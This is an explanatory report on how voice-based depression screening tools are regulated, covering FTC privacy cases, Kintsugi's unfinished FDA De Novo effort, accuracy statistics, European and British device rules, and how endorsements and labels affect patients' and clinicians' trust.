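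A voice recording is most useful to someone who wants to misuse it when it comes from an employer's screening programme, where the employee's name, salary and manager are all known. Europe addresses this risk with a ban, while American law relies mainly on the employee's ability to refuse.

### Enforcement against mental health companies

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, including companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023, BetterHelp, an online therapy service, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp had promised to keep this information private. The FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to get users' express consent before disclosing such data for other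 purposes.

Cerebral, a telehealth company that treats depression and anxiety, settled a similar case in 2024. The FTC said Cerebral had passed information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. The FTC said it had also sent more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, whose wording could reveal their treatment to anyone who saw them. Cerebral agreed to pay over $7 million, most of it for refunds. It paid only $2 million of the original $10 million civil penalty because it couldn't afford the rest.

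Neither case involved voice recordings, and the FTC appears to have brought no public case against a voice screening company. The most relevant precedent is Amazon's 2023 settlement over Alexa, its voice assistant. The FTC and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed not to improve its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

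All three cases rested partly on broken promises. If a company calls its voice check-in "private", as Canary Speech does, the FTC can compare that claim with how the company handles the recordings. A company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. Since 2024, an updated FTC rule has also made clear that many health apps must notify users if the apps disclose health data without permission. Notification helps users find out what happened, but it doesn't erase what advertisers have already learned.

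### When the company closes

Data from voice screening can outlast the company that collected it. Kintsugi has closed, but people have already downloaded copies of its public dataset. Leaving the audio out of the dataset was the most important precaution. However, participants who now regret taking part can't withdraw their questionnaire answers from those copies.

More than 80 schools in Cincinnati had used Clarigent Health's app, which transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to assess suicide risk. The company vacated its office and shut down its website in early 2025, two months after a newspaper investigation, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. A legal right to have data deleted is difficult to use when there is nobody to receive the request.

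In a formal bankruptcy, the recordings may be among the few things creditors can sell. If the company's privacy policy forbade the sale of personal information, US bankruptcy law requires the court to appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale before the court can approve it. But many privacy policies allow data to pass to a buyer, in which case this safeguard does not apply. The law also defines personal information mainly by details such as names, addresses and phone numbers, so it may not cover a recording without a name attached.

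Washington's health data law has a similar gap. It normally requires a signed authorisation to sell data, but not when the data is transferred in a bankruptcy and the buyer agrees to follow the law. In Europe, a buyer would need its own legal basis under the GDPR and couldn't automatically use old depression recordings for a new purpose.

State officials can still object, as 42 attorneys general did when the bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI planned to sell its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). A hospital buying a voice tool can do better by requiring in the contract that the vendor delete recordings within days of producing a score, so that a failed company has little left to sell.

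## What medical device regulators ask for

Hospitals can protect voice recordings through contracts, but few can check whether a depression score is accurate, so medical device regulators have to do it. Kintsugi discussed its voice screening tool with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for four years and closed in February 2026 without authorisation. Its case provides the fullest public record of what a regulator wants from such a tool, though nearly all of that record comes from the company.

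In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Most new devices reach the US market because they resemble one already on sale. A company whose product has no such match can use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Jay Gupta, an FDA official who works on neurodiagnostic devices, explained the route at a public hearing, transcribed in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). If the FDA authorises the device, it can set conditions for the whole category, such as clinical testing and a plan for monitoring the product after launch.

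Later products can then enter the category by showing that they are similar to one already in it, so the first company pays to work out rules that its competitors can use. For example, in 2021, after reviewing a product called Canvas Dx, the FDA created a category for software that helps doctors diagnose autism in children. By November 2025 it had authorised two such devices.

### Four meetings in four years

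Kintsugi met with the FDA once a year for a one-hour pre-submission meeting, where a company gets advice before it asks for a decision. Kintsugi's slides list the topics of these meetings.

| Year | Subjects | What the FDA needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | De Novo route, reference standard | Is this a new kind of device, and what counts as the right answer? |
| 2023 | Intended use, reference standard, pilot results, design of the main trial | Who will use the tool, on which patients and for what? |
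| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, statistical plan, settling of disputed diagnoses | How accurate must it be, and who decides whether a patient is depressed? |
| 2025 | Clinical utility, precision, human factors | Does a result help, would a repeat test give the same one, and do users understand it? |

The reference standard came up in both of the first two years, and the main trial used the SCID-5 interview. Kintsugi's chief executive, Grace Chang, said at the 2025 hearing that each one took one and a half to two hours. A trial of 1,000 people would need at least 1,500 hours of clinicians' time, which the company's earlier questionnaire studies hadn't needed.

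The intended use determines what a company has to prove. In its trial registration, Kintsugi described a tool that screens patients aged 22 and over for vocal signs of a current moderate to severe depressive episode. Only professionals licensed to screen for depression would use it, and it would not replace their own assessment. This use is much narrower than the one in the slides, which also advertise anxiety detection and monitoring. Even a successful trial would not have supported a consumer app whose users read their own results.

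Kintsugi planned to enrol up to 1,000 English-speaking adults who reported some disruption to daily life, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating. This would have made the test usefully harder, because participants without depression would often have had problems too. The company also barred anyone who had taken part in its earlier studies, so the model couldn't benefit from earlier recordings of the same people.

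Other exclusions would have made the trial's participants less like a clinic's patients. Kintsugi left out people who had ever smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day on average, and people with a history of stroke, dementia or traumatic brain injury. Heavy smoking can change a voice and is more common among people with depression. A clinic would have to screen these patients some other way or use the tool without evidence that it works for them.

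The 2024 meeting covered the "lower bound" of sensitivity and specificity, meaning the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval. If the lower bound had to be 75 percent and 300 people in the trial were depressed, the tool would have to detect about 80 percent of them, because the interval around that result would run from roughly 75 to 85 percent. In the company's published test of its first model, the whole interval for sensitivity was below 75 percent.

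In a statistical plan, the company commits to its analysis before it sees the results. This would have prevented Kintsugi from picking a threshold that happened to suit the test group, a weakness of several published voice studies. The plan for what the slides call adjudication would have set out what to do when clinicians disagreed about a patient's diagnosis.

The 2025 meeting covered precision and human factors studies as well as accuracy. A precision study checks whether repeated measurements give the same result, and Cigna's stress tool failed this test. A human factors study checks whether people use a product correctly. For example, it could show whether nurses take "Signs of Depression Not Detected" to mean that a patient is well.

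Clinical utility means that the result improves a decision or a patient's care. Chang's evidence came from Dreavita, a behavioural health company that had used the tool in a few hundred visits. She described a veteran who came for help with post-traumatic stress and said the software flagged him for depression at his first visit. She also said that about half as many patients dropped out after the clinic began telling new patients how many visits each therapist's clients usually needed to feel better. That message may well encourage people to stay, but it could do so even if the voice scores behind it were wrong.

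### When clinicians disagree

Chang argued that even a perfect tool would look mediocre next to the SCID-5, because clinicians often disagree about who is depressed. She cited a kappa of 0.28. Kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two clinicians interview the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 50. They would agree on about 50 patients by chance alone. If they agree on 64, kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.28.

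According to Chang, a perfect model would reach only 75 percent sensitivity and specificity against such a standard. She didn't show her calculation, but the figure is about right. If half the patients are depressed, and the two clinicians are right equally often and make unrelated mistakes, each must be right 76.5 percent of the time for them to agree on 64 percent of patients. Both would be right for 58.5 percent of patients and both wrong for 5.5 percent, which adds up to 64 percent. A tool that never made a mistake would therefore agree with either clinician only 76.5 percent of the time.

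In a trial with 500 depressed people and 500 others, the confidence interval around 76.5 percent would run from about 73 to 80 percent, so a perfect tool would probably fail a test that required a lower bound of 75 percent. If the FDA set such a minimum, the company had a legitimate complaint. But neither the slides nor Chang's testimony gives the FDA's minimum, and she presented 75 percent only as the most a perfect model could achieve.

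The weak point is the kappa of 0.28, for which Kintsugi gave no source. It matches the result for major depression in field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, published in 2013. But clinicians in those trials used their ordinary interviews, not the SCID-5, whose fixed structure is partly meant to reduce disagreement. If two SCID-5 interviews had a kappa of 0.7, a perfect tool could reach about 92 percent by the same calculation.

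A company can also improve the reference standard by having three clinicians assess every patient separately and using the majority verdict. If each clinician were right 76.5 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 86 percent of the time. This would triple the cost of the interviews, a serious burden for a small company, but it would be a better way to handle disagreement between clinicians than accepting a lower score.

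An unreliable standard also makes a bad tool harder to recognise. Suppose a tool agrees with one of these clinicians about 71 percent of patients. It could be right about 95 percent of patients if it disagrees whenever the clinician is wrong, or only 48 percent if it repeats all the clinician's mistakes and adds its own. Both extremes are unlikely, but a tool could easily share some mistakes with clinicians. Under the kappa argument, a modest score doesn't prove that a tool is bad, but the company still had to show that its tool was good.

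### Is an imperfect tool better than no screening?

Chang also argued that clinics screen for depression in less than 4 percent of primary care visits, while the tool, if run at every visit, would give a clear answer in 65 percent of them even with no clear answer in the other 35 percent. The slides call this a 15-fold increase in "real, usable screening impact". Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025) attributes the 4 percent figure to "some estimates" for outpatient settings, so it isn't precise.

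The comparison counts answers, right or wrong. The table instead estimates what would happen to 1,000 patients, 86 of whom have depression. It assumes a sensitivity and specificity of 75 percent for the voice tool and 88 percent, the figure Mazur and colleagues cited, for the PHQ-9. It also assumes that indeterminate results are equally common in people with and without depression.

| Approach | Depressed patients found | Wrongly cleared | Left without an answer | False alarms |
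|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at 4% of visits | 3 | fewer than 1 | 83 | 4 |
| Voice tool alone | 42 | 14 | 30 | 149 |
| Voice tool, then PHQ-9 if indeterminate | 68 | 18 | 0 | 187 |
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 76 | 10 | 0 | 110 |

If clinics really screen so few people, the voice tool would find far more people with depression than they do now, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But it would also produce about 145 more false alarms and wrongly clear 14 depressed patients. Gupta told the hearing that inaccurate results could delay a diagnosis, lead to the wrong treatment or cause staff to miss a crisis, including a risk of suicide.

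Chang said that patients with indeterminate results should fill in the paper questionnaire. That would be 350 of every 1,000 patients, nearly nine times as many as she said clinics manage now. A clinic that could do this might do better to give the form to everyone, which would find more cases with fewer false alarms. The voice tool makes more sense where staff have no time for forms, such as on short phone calls, but then the 350 patients with indeterminate results would get no answer.

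### How Kintsugi closed

Kintsugi wrote in its closing letter that it had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which readers could easily take to mean it had been cleared. It later conceded that it may not have "reached the finish line". The letter mentions neither a completed De Novo request nor a rejection.

The best news account is Hart's *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026), for which he interviewed Chang for The Verge. He reports that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi never filed its De Novo request, though the article's author admits having no inside knowledge.

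The slides seem to contradict this, because they refer to a trial "in its FDA De Novo submission". But at the same hearing Chang called the trial "upcoming", although the company had planned to finish it that month. Most likely, Kintsugi never completed its request, so the FDA had nothing to reject and headlines that reported a rejection were wrong.

Chang said the company had spent more than $16 million seeking authorisation and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish, according to Nico in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups. The company had raised about $28 million, so more than half had gone on this process. Chang told the hearing that each round of FDA feedback could take a hundred days or more. She told Hart she had spent a lot of time teaching the regulator about AI, and that federal government shutdowns had caused further delays.

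Hart also notes that the process can force a company to freeze a model it would otherwise keep improving. The FDA partly addressed this in guidance it completed in August 2025, which lets a company describe the changes it plans to make, such as retraining on new recordings, and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

Faster approval might not have saved Kintsugi. Innolitics lists companies that failed even after the FDA had authorised their products. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised treatment apps when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and Better Therapeutics laid off all its staff eight months after its diabetes app was authorised. Insurers want proof that a product helps patients and saves money in ordinary care, and a company that has spent its funds on authorisation may have no money left to gather it. Innolitics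 would like the FDA to ask for less evidence before launch and more afterwards, though it has an interest in the argument because it sells advice to companies seeking authorisation.

Kintsugi released its models to the public, but the FDA has never authorised them. Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect. Another company could use one of the models as a starting point, but it would probably have to repeat much of the testing.

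### Advice from the 2025 committee

Chang testified on 6 November 2025 to the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice to the FDA isn't binding. The meeting was about mental health devices that use generative AI, and most of the discussion concerned a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression. The committee's advice applies to Kintsugi's tool only by analogy, because the tool produces a score and doesn't converse with patients.

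Much of the committee's advice would still suit a voice screening tool. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members wanted companies to address model bias and to recruit trial participants who resemble real patients. They asked for analyses that account for missed cases, and for monitoring after launch that follows trends over time. They also wanted the product's label to explain how it uses people's data, where the study data came from and how the company showed the product works.

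These recommendations cover data control and accuracy across groups, two of the three things people ask of voice tools, but only in general terms. For example, the committee set no maximum gap in sensitivity between men and women and no minimum number of Black or older participants.

The members were more cautious about products that work without a clinician. They suggested that such a product might have to perform as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials. Consumer voice apps have very little evidence that meets that standard.

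Gupta addressed consent more directly, saying that users may not realise a product is analysing their voice for medical purposes and that the FDA considers whether patients know what information the product uses. A clinic whose tool runs in the background would therefore have to tell patients about it.

### The wellness exemption

A company can avoid most of these demands by claiming only that its product promotes general wellness. The FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for low-risk wellness products that make no claim to detect or treat a disease. At the hearing, FDA official Gioia Guerrieri gave the example of an app that sends daily tips for reducing stress. An app that treats a psychiatric disorder with computerised behavioural therapy does need FDA review.

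Voice apps with almost the same software can fall on either side of this line. A "mental fitness" score is easier to defend as wellness than a message about signs of depression, even if both are based on pitch and pauses. Sonde chose to offer a mental fitness score. Canary Speech's consumer check-in names anxiety and depression, which makes the exemption harder to claim.

The exemption makes sense for a meditation timer, which can do little harm if it's useless, but less sense for a voice score, which can falsely reassure someone with depression. Innolitics reasonably complains that companies which avoid medical claims can reach patients without clinical evidence, while those that seek authorisation run out of money. Kintsugi published a sensitivity, a specificity and a breakdown by demographic group, none of which a wellness app needs, and still couldn't get to market as a medical device.

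Another exemption covers some software that supports clinicians' decisions. It applies only if clinicians can check the basis for a recommendation themselves, and it excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. A voice tool would probably fail both conditions, since it analyses a sound signal and gives a score that a doctor can't trace to particular symptoms. Canary Speech describes its product for clinics as "clinical decision support", but that label alone doesn't exempt it.

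The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026, according to *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework*, which Bornstein and Lopez (2026) wrote for their law firm's clients. The revised guidance still distinguishes promoting wellness from detecting disease, so a company that wants to tell people they may be depressed can't rely on the wellness exemption.

### New proposals in 2026

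In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), the FDA proposes three kinds of evidence: large-scale laboratory testing, confirmation with real users, and monitoring after launch. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring later.

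One option in the paper, "shadow deployment", would suit voice screening particularly well. The software runs silently during real care, and researchers compare its output with clinicians' decisions or with what later happens to patients. A voice tool can listen without affecting the conversation, but this design doesn't work for a chatbot because its replies change what the patient says next. Patients would still need to know about the tool. The study at Highmark Health came close to this design, except that the researchers analysed the calls afterwards.

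The FDA has also begun a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets selected companies sell a device while they collect the evidence for a full application. Innolitics names four participants: Limbic, SonderMind, Cadence and Dexcom. Limbic's product is an AI voice agent that gives talking therapy over the phone to people with depression, with clinicians supervising. None of the four products is a voice screening tool.

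A scheme like this might have helped Kintsugi, which needed income while it finished its trial. But it also means that patients use a device before anyone knows how well it works. A clinic monitoring a screening tool will soon learn about false alarms, because it assesses the people the tool flags, but it won't learn about missed cases unless it also assesses some of the people the tool clears.

### European and British rules

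In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosing a disease is a medical device, and most of it belongs to class IIa or higher. The class rises if a wrong result could cause serious harm, so a manufacturer of depression screening software would have to consider the risk of suicide. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the technical documents and clinical evidence, before putting the CE mark on its product.

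A device that needs this outside check also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so it will have to meet the Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy from August 2028. The Act's rules on emotion recognition may apply sooner. Like the American committee, the Act sets no minimum sensitivity for any group.

EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in class III, the highest class. A voice tool in class IIa could therefore carry a CE mark while its accuracy for men, older people or speakers with an accent remained confidential.

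The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its purpose and what the software does. Software that analyses a person's data to screen for depression is probably a device, but a page of general advice about low mood isn't.

Great Britain still uses older rules than the EU, and they put much software in class I, the lowest. The manufacturer of a class I device declares that its own product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. Software that directly diagnoses a condition belongs in a higher class and needs an outside assessment, so a company has a reason to describe its tool as an aid to clinicians. Since June 2025, manufacturers of devices in every class have also had stricter duties to monitor them and report serious incidents.

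### Has any voice screening tool been cleared?

As of December 2026, the FDA appears not to have authorised any voice screening tool for depression. The diagnostic products Gupta named at the hearing were for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In October 2026, *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company, found six autism aids on the FDA's list of AI devices but no tool for diagnosing depression.

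The FDA said in 2025 that it had authorised no generative AI device for mental health, and Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found none among the 1,614 entries on this list in September 2026. That finding alone doesn't rule out the list including a voice tool that only produces a score, because such a tool isn't generative AI.

The position in Europe and the UK is less certain. A notified body can certify a product without the kind of public decision the FDA issues, and a class I registration in Britain shows only that the manufacturer has declared its product compliant. A hospital told that a voice tool is "registered" or "CE marked" should ask for the certificate and read the intended purpose on it. Approval to track general wellbeing, or to monitor patients who already have a diagnosis, wouldn't cover screening new patients for depression.

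## Endorsement by clinicians and health bodies

No major health body appears to have endorsed voice screening for depression, though a clinic might look for a professional body's opinion when it can't find a regulator's decision on a voice tool. The clearest statement comes from the American Psychiatric Association, which in January 2026 described the technology as "not yet ready for use in practice".

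### What professional bodies have said

That verdict comes from a single clause in an article on the American Psychiatric Association's website, not from a formal position statement. Most of the article is encouraging, and it cites a review in which voice measures identified people with depression with 78 to 96 percent accuracy. The reasons it gives for waiting are technical problems, a lack of standards, and doubt about how the tools will perform in the real world and across diverse groups.

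The caution deserves more weight than the accuracy figures. According to the article, voice analysis correctly identified moderate to severe depression more than 70 percent of the time in a study of nearly 15,000 adults. The study was Kintsugi's first test, and most of those adults only supplied training data. The article leaves that out, along with the indeterminate results and the company's part in the research.

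The World Health Organization (WHO) published recommendations on AI and mental health in March 2026, but they don't mention voice screening. They came from an online workshop of more than 30 experts, according to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). The experts were mainly worried about people, especially the young, turning to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They made three recommendations:

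- Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern.
- Assessments of AI products should include their effects on mental health, including long-term effects such as emotional dependence.
- Developers should design mental health support tools with experts and people who have experienced mental illness, use the best available evidence, and adapt the tools to local languages and cultures.

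Only the last of these is very relevant to voice screening. A tool trained almost entirely on American English would not meet it in most of the world.

In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use. It appears to have no guidance on voice screening. Its closest guidance is *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), which covers software that collects information from people before their first assessment for talking therapy. The committee compared this software with the usual referral process (NICE, *Committee discussion*). By the same standard, a voice tool would have to improve on what a service already does. England's talking therapy services already use the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires, and in the German hospital study, adding speech to questionnaires barely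 improved accuracy.

Many products reach NICE without this kind of evidence. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the most common essential evidence gap was in effectiveness data, because studies didn't compare the product with standard care or didn't last long enough.

Psychologists' organisations have issued only general advice. The American Psychological Association (2025) published an advisory on AI chatbots and wellness apps, with a disclaimer that naming a product does not mean endorsing it. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) has six priorities for digital technology, including "Enhance, Not Replace" and "Transparent & Controllable". A voice tool that prompts a doctor to ask more questions fits "Enhance, Not Replace", but "Transparent & Controllable" is harder to meet when the score comes from 768 unlabelled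 numbers.

### The recommendation that developers cite

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-supported panel of independent experts, recommends screening all adults for depression. Mazur and colleagues open their paper on Kintsugi's first model with this recommendation, then cite the same 4 percent screening estimate that Kintsugi gave the FDA. They imply that doctors should screen everyone but don't have time, and that a voice tool would make such screening possible.

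The recommendation supports only the first step. The task force based its advice largely on trials in which patients filled in questionnaires, and in many of those trials staff also helped arrange treatment. The task force did not evaluate voice tools. A clinic that replaced the PHQ-9 with a less accurate test, or flagged people it had no capacity to treat, could not assume that its patients would benefit as the trial patients did.

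Developers also have a commercial reason to mention the task force. Most private insurers in the United States must cover the services it recommends at no cost to the patient, so a company would gain a great deal if insurers accepted its product as depression screening.

### What each kind of endorsement checks

| Endorsement | What it checks | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory authorisation | Safety and accuracy for one stated use | The company pays for the studies and, in most cases, a review fee |
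| Clinical guideline | Whether an approach helps patients, judged from all the available studies | A government or professional society |
| Journal publication | Whether the methods and conclusions look sound to a few outside experts | The study's funder, often the company; reviewers normally work unpaid |
| Hospital purchase | Price, security and fit with existing systems; accuracy only if the hospital tests it | The hospital, unless the vendor offers a free trial |
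| Clinician's testimonial | One person's experience | Nobody, or the company if it employs the clinician |

Vendors often use the word "validated" without making clear which of these they mean. Canary Speech's *Why Patients and Clinicians Trust Voice for Mental Wellness Screening* has a section headed "Validated by Patients and Clinicians", based on a satisfaction survey in which 82 participants rated voice screening 4.4 out of 5. The company doesn't say how many were clinicians. It reports that 95.5 percent found voice analysis beneficial, which is impossible if all 82 answered, since 78 people would be 95.1 percent and 79 would be 96.3 percent. Even an accurate satisfaction figure can't show that the software detects depression.

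Kintsugi's slides for the FDA describe its tool as "validated in prospective, double-blind pivotal study", although that trial had not yet taken place. This matters because a pivotal study is the main evidence a regulator uses to decide whether a device works.

A company can also gain credibility from sources outside medicine. In September 2026, Canary Speech (2026) announced its place on TIME magazine's list of the world's top health technology companies, which it called a "prestigious award". A company ranking is very weak evidence of any one product's accuracy.

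Doctors who promote a tool may work for its maker. *The Silent Signals of Burnout* (Hsu, 2026) is about what employers miss about their staff's mental health. Hsu is a physician and, as the article discloses, Canary Speech's chief medical officer.

An independent clinician's testimonial can mislead too. A doctor might remember patients a tool flagged correctly, especially a cheerful one who turned out to be seriously ill, but would rarely learn about the people it missed.

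Independent funding is valuable because a company can choose which studies to run and which results to publish. Studies funded by companies can still be useful. Kintsugi, for example, helped produce the paper that showed how often its own tool missed depressed men. As an example of independent funding, pharmaphorum's *Wellcome donates £2m to UK's digital mental health drive* reports that Wellcome, a medical charity, gave an extra £2 million to NICE and the UK's medical device regulator to develop ways of assessing digital mental health products.

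### Does an endorsement change trust?

The best evidence concerns a heart monitor. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 US patients to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app for detecting an irregular heartbeat. Participants saw 16 pairs of information labels and chose from each pair the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The researchers varied eight pieces of information on the labels to estimate the effect of each.

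| Information on the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, compared with no mention | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy, compared with low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Healthcare provider checks results, compared with no mention | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care, compared with no mention | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, compared with opting out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
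| Endorsement by medical experts, compared with no mention | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation, compared with internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety checks, compared with reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Regulatory approval increased trust at least as much as high accuracy did, and more than twice as much as expert endorsement did. External validation, testing a device on data from outside its original development, made little difference. This is worrying because external validation is one of the best ways to find out whether published accuracy will hold up in a new clinic. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because every label mentioned some form of validation, whereas half didn't mention approval.

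Regulatory approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people with high health literacy and by 13.6 points among those with low health literacy. Perhaps people need to know what a regulator does before its approval can reassure them. If so, an endorsement is least helpful to the patients who most need a simple way to judge whether to trust a tool. However, the sample is a poor guide to such patients, since 78 percent of participants who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

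Experiments on depression screening have been much weaker. In *Eyes don’t lie* (2025), 47 people with depressive symptoms used an app to choose between two results, one labelled "doctor-generated" and the other "AI-generated". Their pupils dilated about equally whichever they chose. The researchers concluded that people engage equally with both kinds of result, but pupil size measures engagement only indirectly, and 47 people are too few to rule out a difference.

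The experiment also had a design flaw. The doctor's result always matched the person's PHQ-9 score, while the app picked the AI result at random. Someone who chose the doctor's result might have trusted doctors more, or might have recognised the right answer.

Shamszare and Choudhury (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Prediction of a task-specific AI-reliance choice from facial expression*, a later study with the same app. Engineering students filled in a questionnaire about ADHD, and 40 of the 60 analysed chose the AI's random result over the correct one. A split that uneven would be unlikely if they had chosen by coin toss. It might mean that the students trusted AI, or that the random result was often more welcome. Either way, most preferred a result that had nothing to do with their answers, so their trust was a poor guide to accuracy.

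The first pilot of the app, reported in *User Trust in a Depression Screening App* (Shahsavar and Choudhury, 2024), had a better design. It showed 17 students two identical explanations of their score, one labelled as coming from AI and the other from a doctor. Eleven chose the AI version and six the doctor's, a difference that chance would produce about a third of the time. When asked directly, the students rated their trust in the two almost equally, at 3.1 out of 4 for AI and 3.2 for the doctor. None of the differences in their brain activity was statistically significant, though the researchers suggest that it revealed deeper trust among those who chose AI.

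*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), a larger experiment, surveyed 142 people about general health information. It varied the label separately from the true source, so some AI-written text was labeled as coming from a human and vice versa. Participants trusted information more when it was labeled as coming from a human.

A doctor who recommends an AI tool may also lose some trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated fictional doctors. Doctors described as using AI for diagnosis scored 3.62 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.88 for doctors whose description didn't mention AI, and participants were less willing to make an appointment with the doctors who used it. The effect was modest, but it gives doctors another reason to want strong evidence before they endorse a voice tool.

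People don't necessarily see a trusted doctor as a substitute for a reliable test. In *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens*, a survey about AI eye examinations, respondents rated the reliability of the examination as even more important than trust in the doctor, with data security third.

### How professionals judge speech tools

Very few studies have asked clinicians to use a speech tool and judge it. In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, Feng and Chaspari (2024) recruited ten people, nine of them doctoral students. Six were studying clinical psychology and the others were studying related subjects such as public health, so most were probably not yet practising clinicians.

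Each participant listened to four interviews from DAIC-WOZ and decided whether each speaker had depression. Three participants had only the audio and subtitles. Another three also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of depression. The remaining four saw the estimate and an explanation, which included the sentences that had most influenced the estimate and a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies.

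In the final survey, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only the estimate, but they also found the system more complex. In the shorter surveys after each recording, trust was higher without explanations. Feng and Chaspari suggest that people need time to trust a complicated system. But the groups had only three and four people, so one unusual participant could account for either result, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

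The study's main limitation, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that it can't show whether explanations help clinicians notice errors. The AI's estimates agreed with the questionnaire scores for all four recordings, so nobody saw it make a clear mistake. If explanations increase trust in wrong results as much as in right ones, they make a tool more dangerous.

The participants' comments are more useful than their ratings. One understood what a spectrogram was but said she would need more practice to learn anything from it. Another noticed that the estimate rose to 0.65 while a speaker was discussing something positive. A third said she would still check the patient against the standard diagnostic criteria whatever the probability, but thought the tool could help staff without mental health training decide whom to refer.

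Practising doctors have said little in public about Kintsugi's results. Rebeca Tenajas, a family physician near Madrid, is an exception, having written to the journal that published them. In *The Role of Voice Analysis in Early Detection*, Tenajas and Miraut (2025) see "considerable promise" in the technology, particularly where doctors are in short supply. They want it to support clinical interviews rather than replace them, and ask for training for doctors, clear information for patients about their recordings, and studies of cost. They warn that software built for Castilian Spanish or English might work less well in Catalan, Basque or Galician.

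These conditions are sensible, but Tenajas and Miraut accept the reported accuracy too readily in their letter. They describe the sensitivity and specificity as similar to those of established screening tools, without mentioning the indeterminate results or the low sensitivity for men. They also call the PHQ-9 efficient and easy to use, but don't explain why a clinic that already uses it would need a voice tool.

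Specialists may be unsure about AI themselves, even when patients rely on their opinion of it. In *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*, psychiatrists rated their understanding of current AI at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Those with AI training were more confident that AI would become important in mental health care, but psychiatrists who were already enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to seek training.

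### When an endorsement is a good shortcut

Rai and colleagues reasonably call borrowed trust a rational shortcut. Most people rely on experts for medicines and surgery, and a voice score is at least as hard to check. A 95 percent accuracy figure from a test with speaker leakage could easily mislead a patient who tried to evaluate the research alone.

An endorsement's value depends on how often the endorser rejects bad tools. Suppose half of all voice tools are good enough to use, and an expert body approves 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that a tool is good from 50 to 82 percent. Approval from a second, equally accurate body raises the chance to 95 percent if that body tests the tool independently, but leaves it at 82 percent if it only repeats the first verdict. An award given to good and bad tools at the same rate leaves the chance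 at 50 percent.

Much of the apparent professional support for Kintsugi's first model comes from repetition of one company study. A journal published the study, the American Psychiatric Association summarised it, and Tenajas and Miraut welcomed it in a letter. All three rest on the same set of recordings, though a hospital manager might count them as three favourable opinions. Neither the association nor Tenajas and Miraut tested the software.

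Cigna's stress test shows the risk of relying on a large organisation's name instead of evidence. Yawer and colleagues found its scores unreliable in a study of only 60 volunteers, which Cigna could have run before launch.

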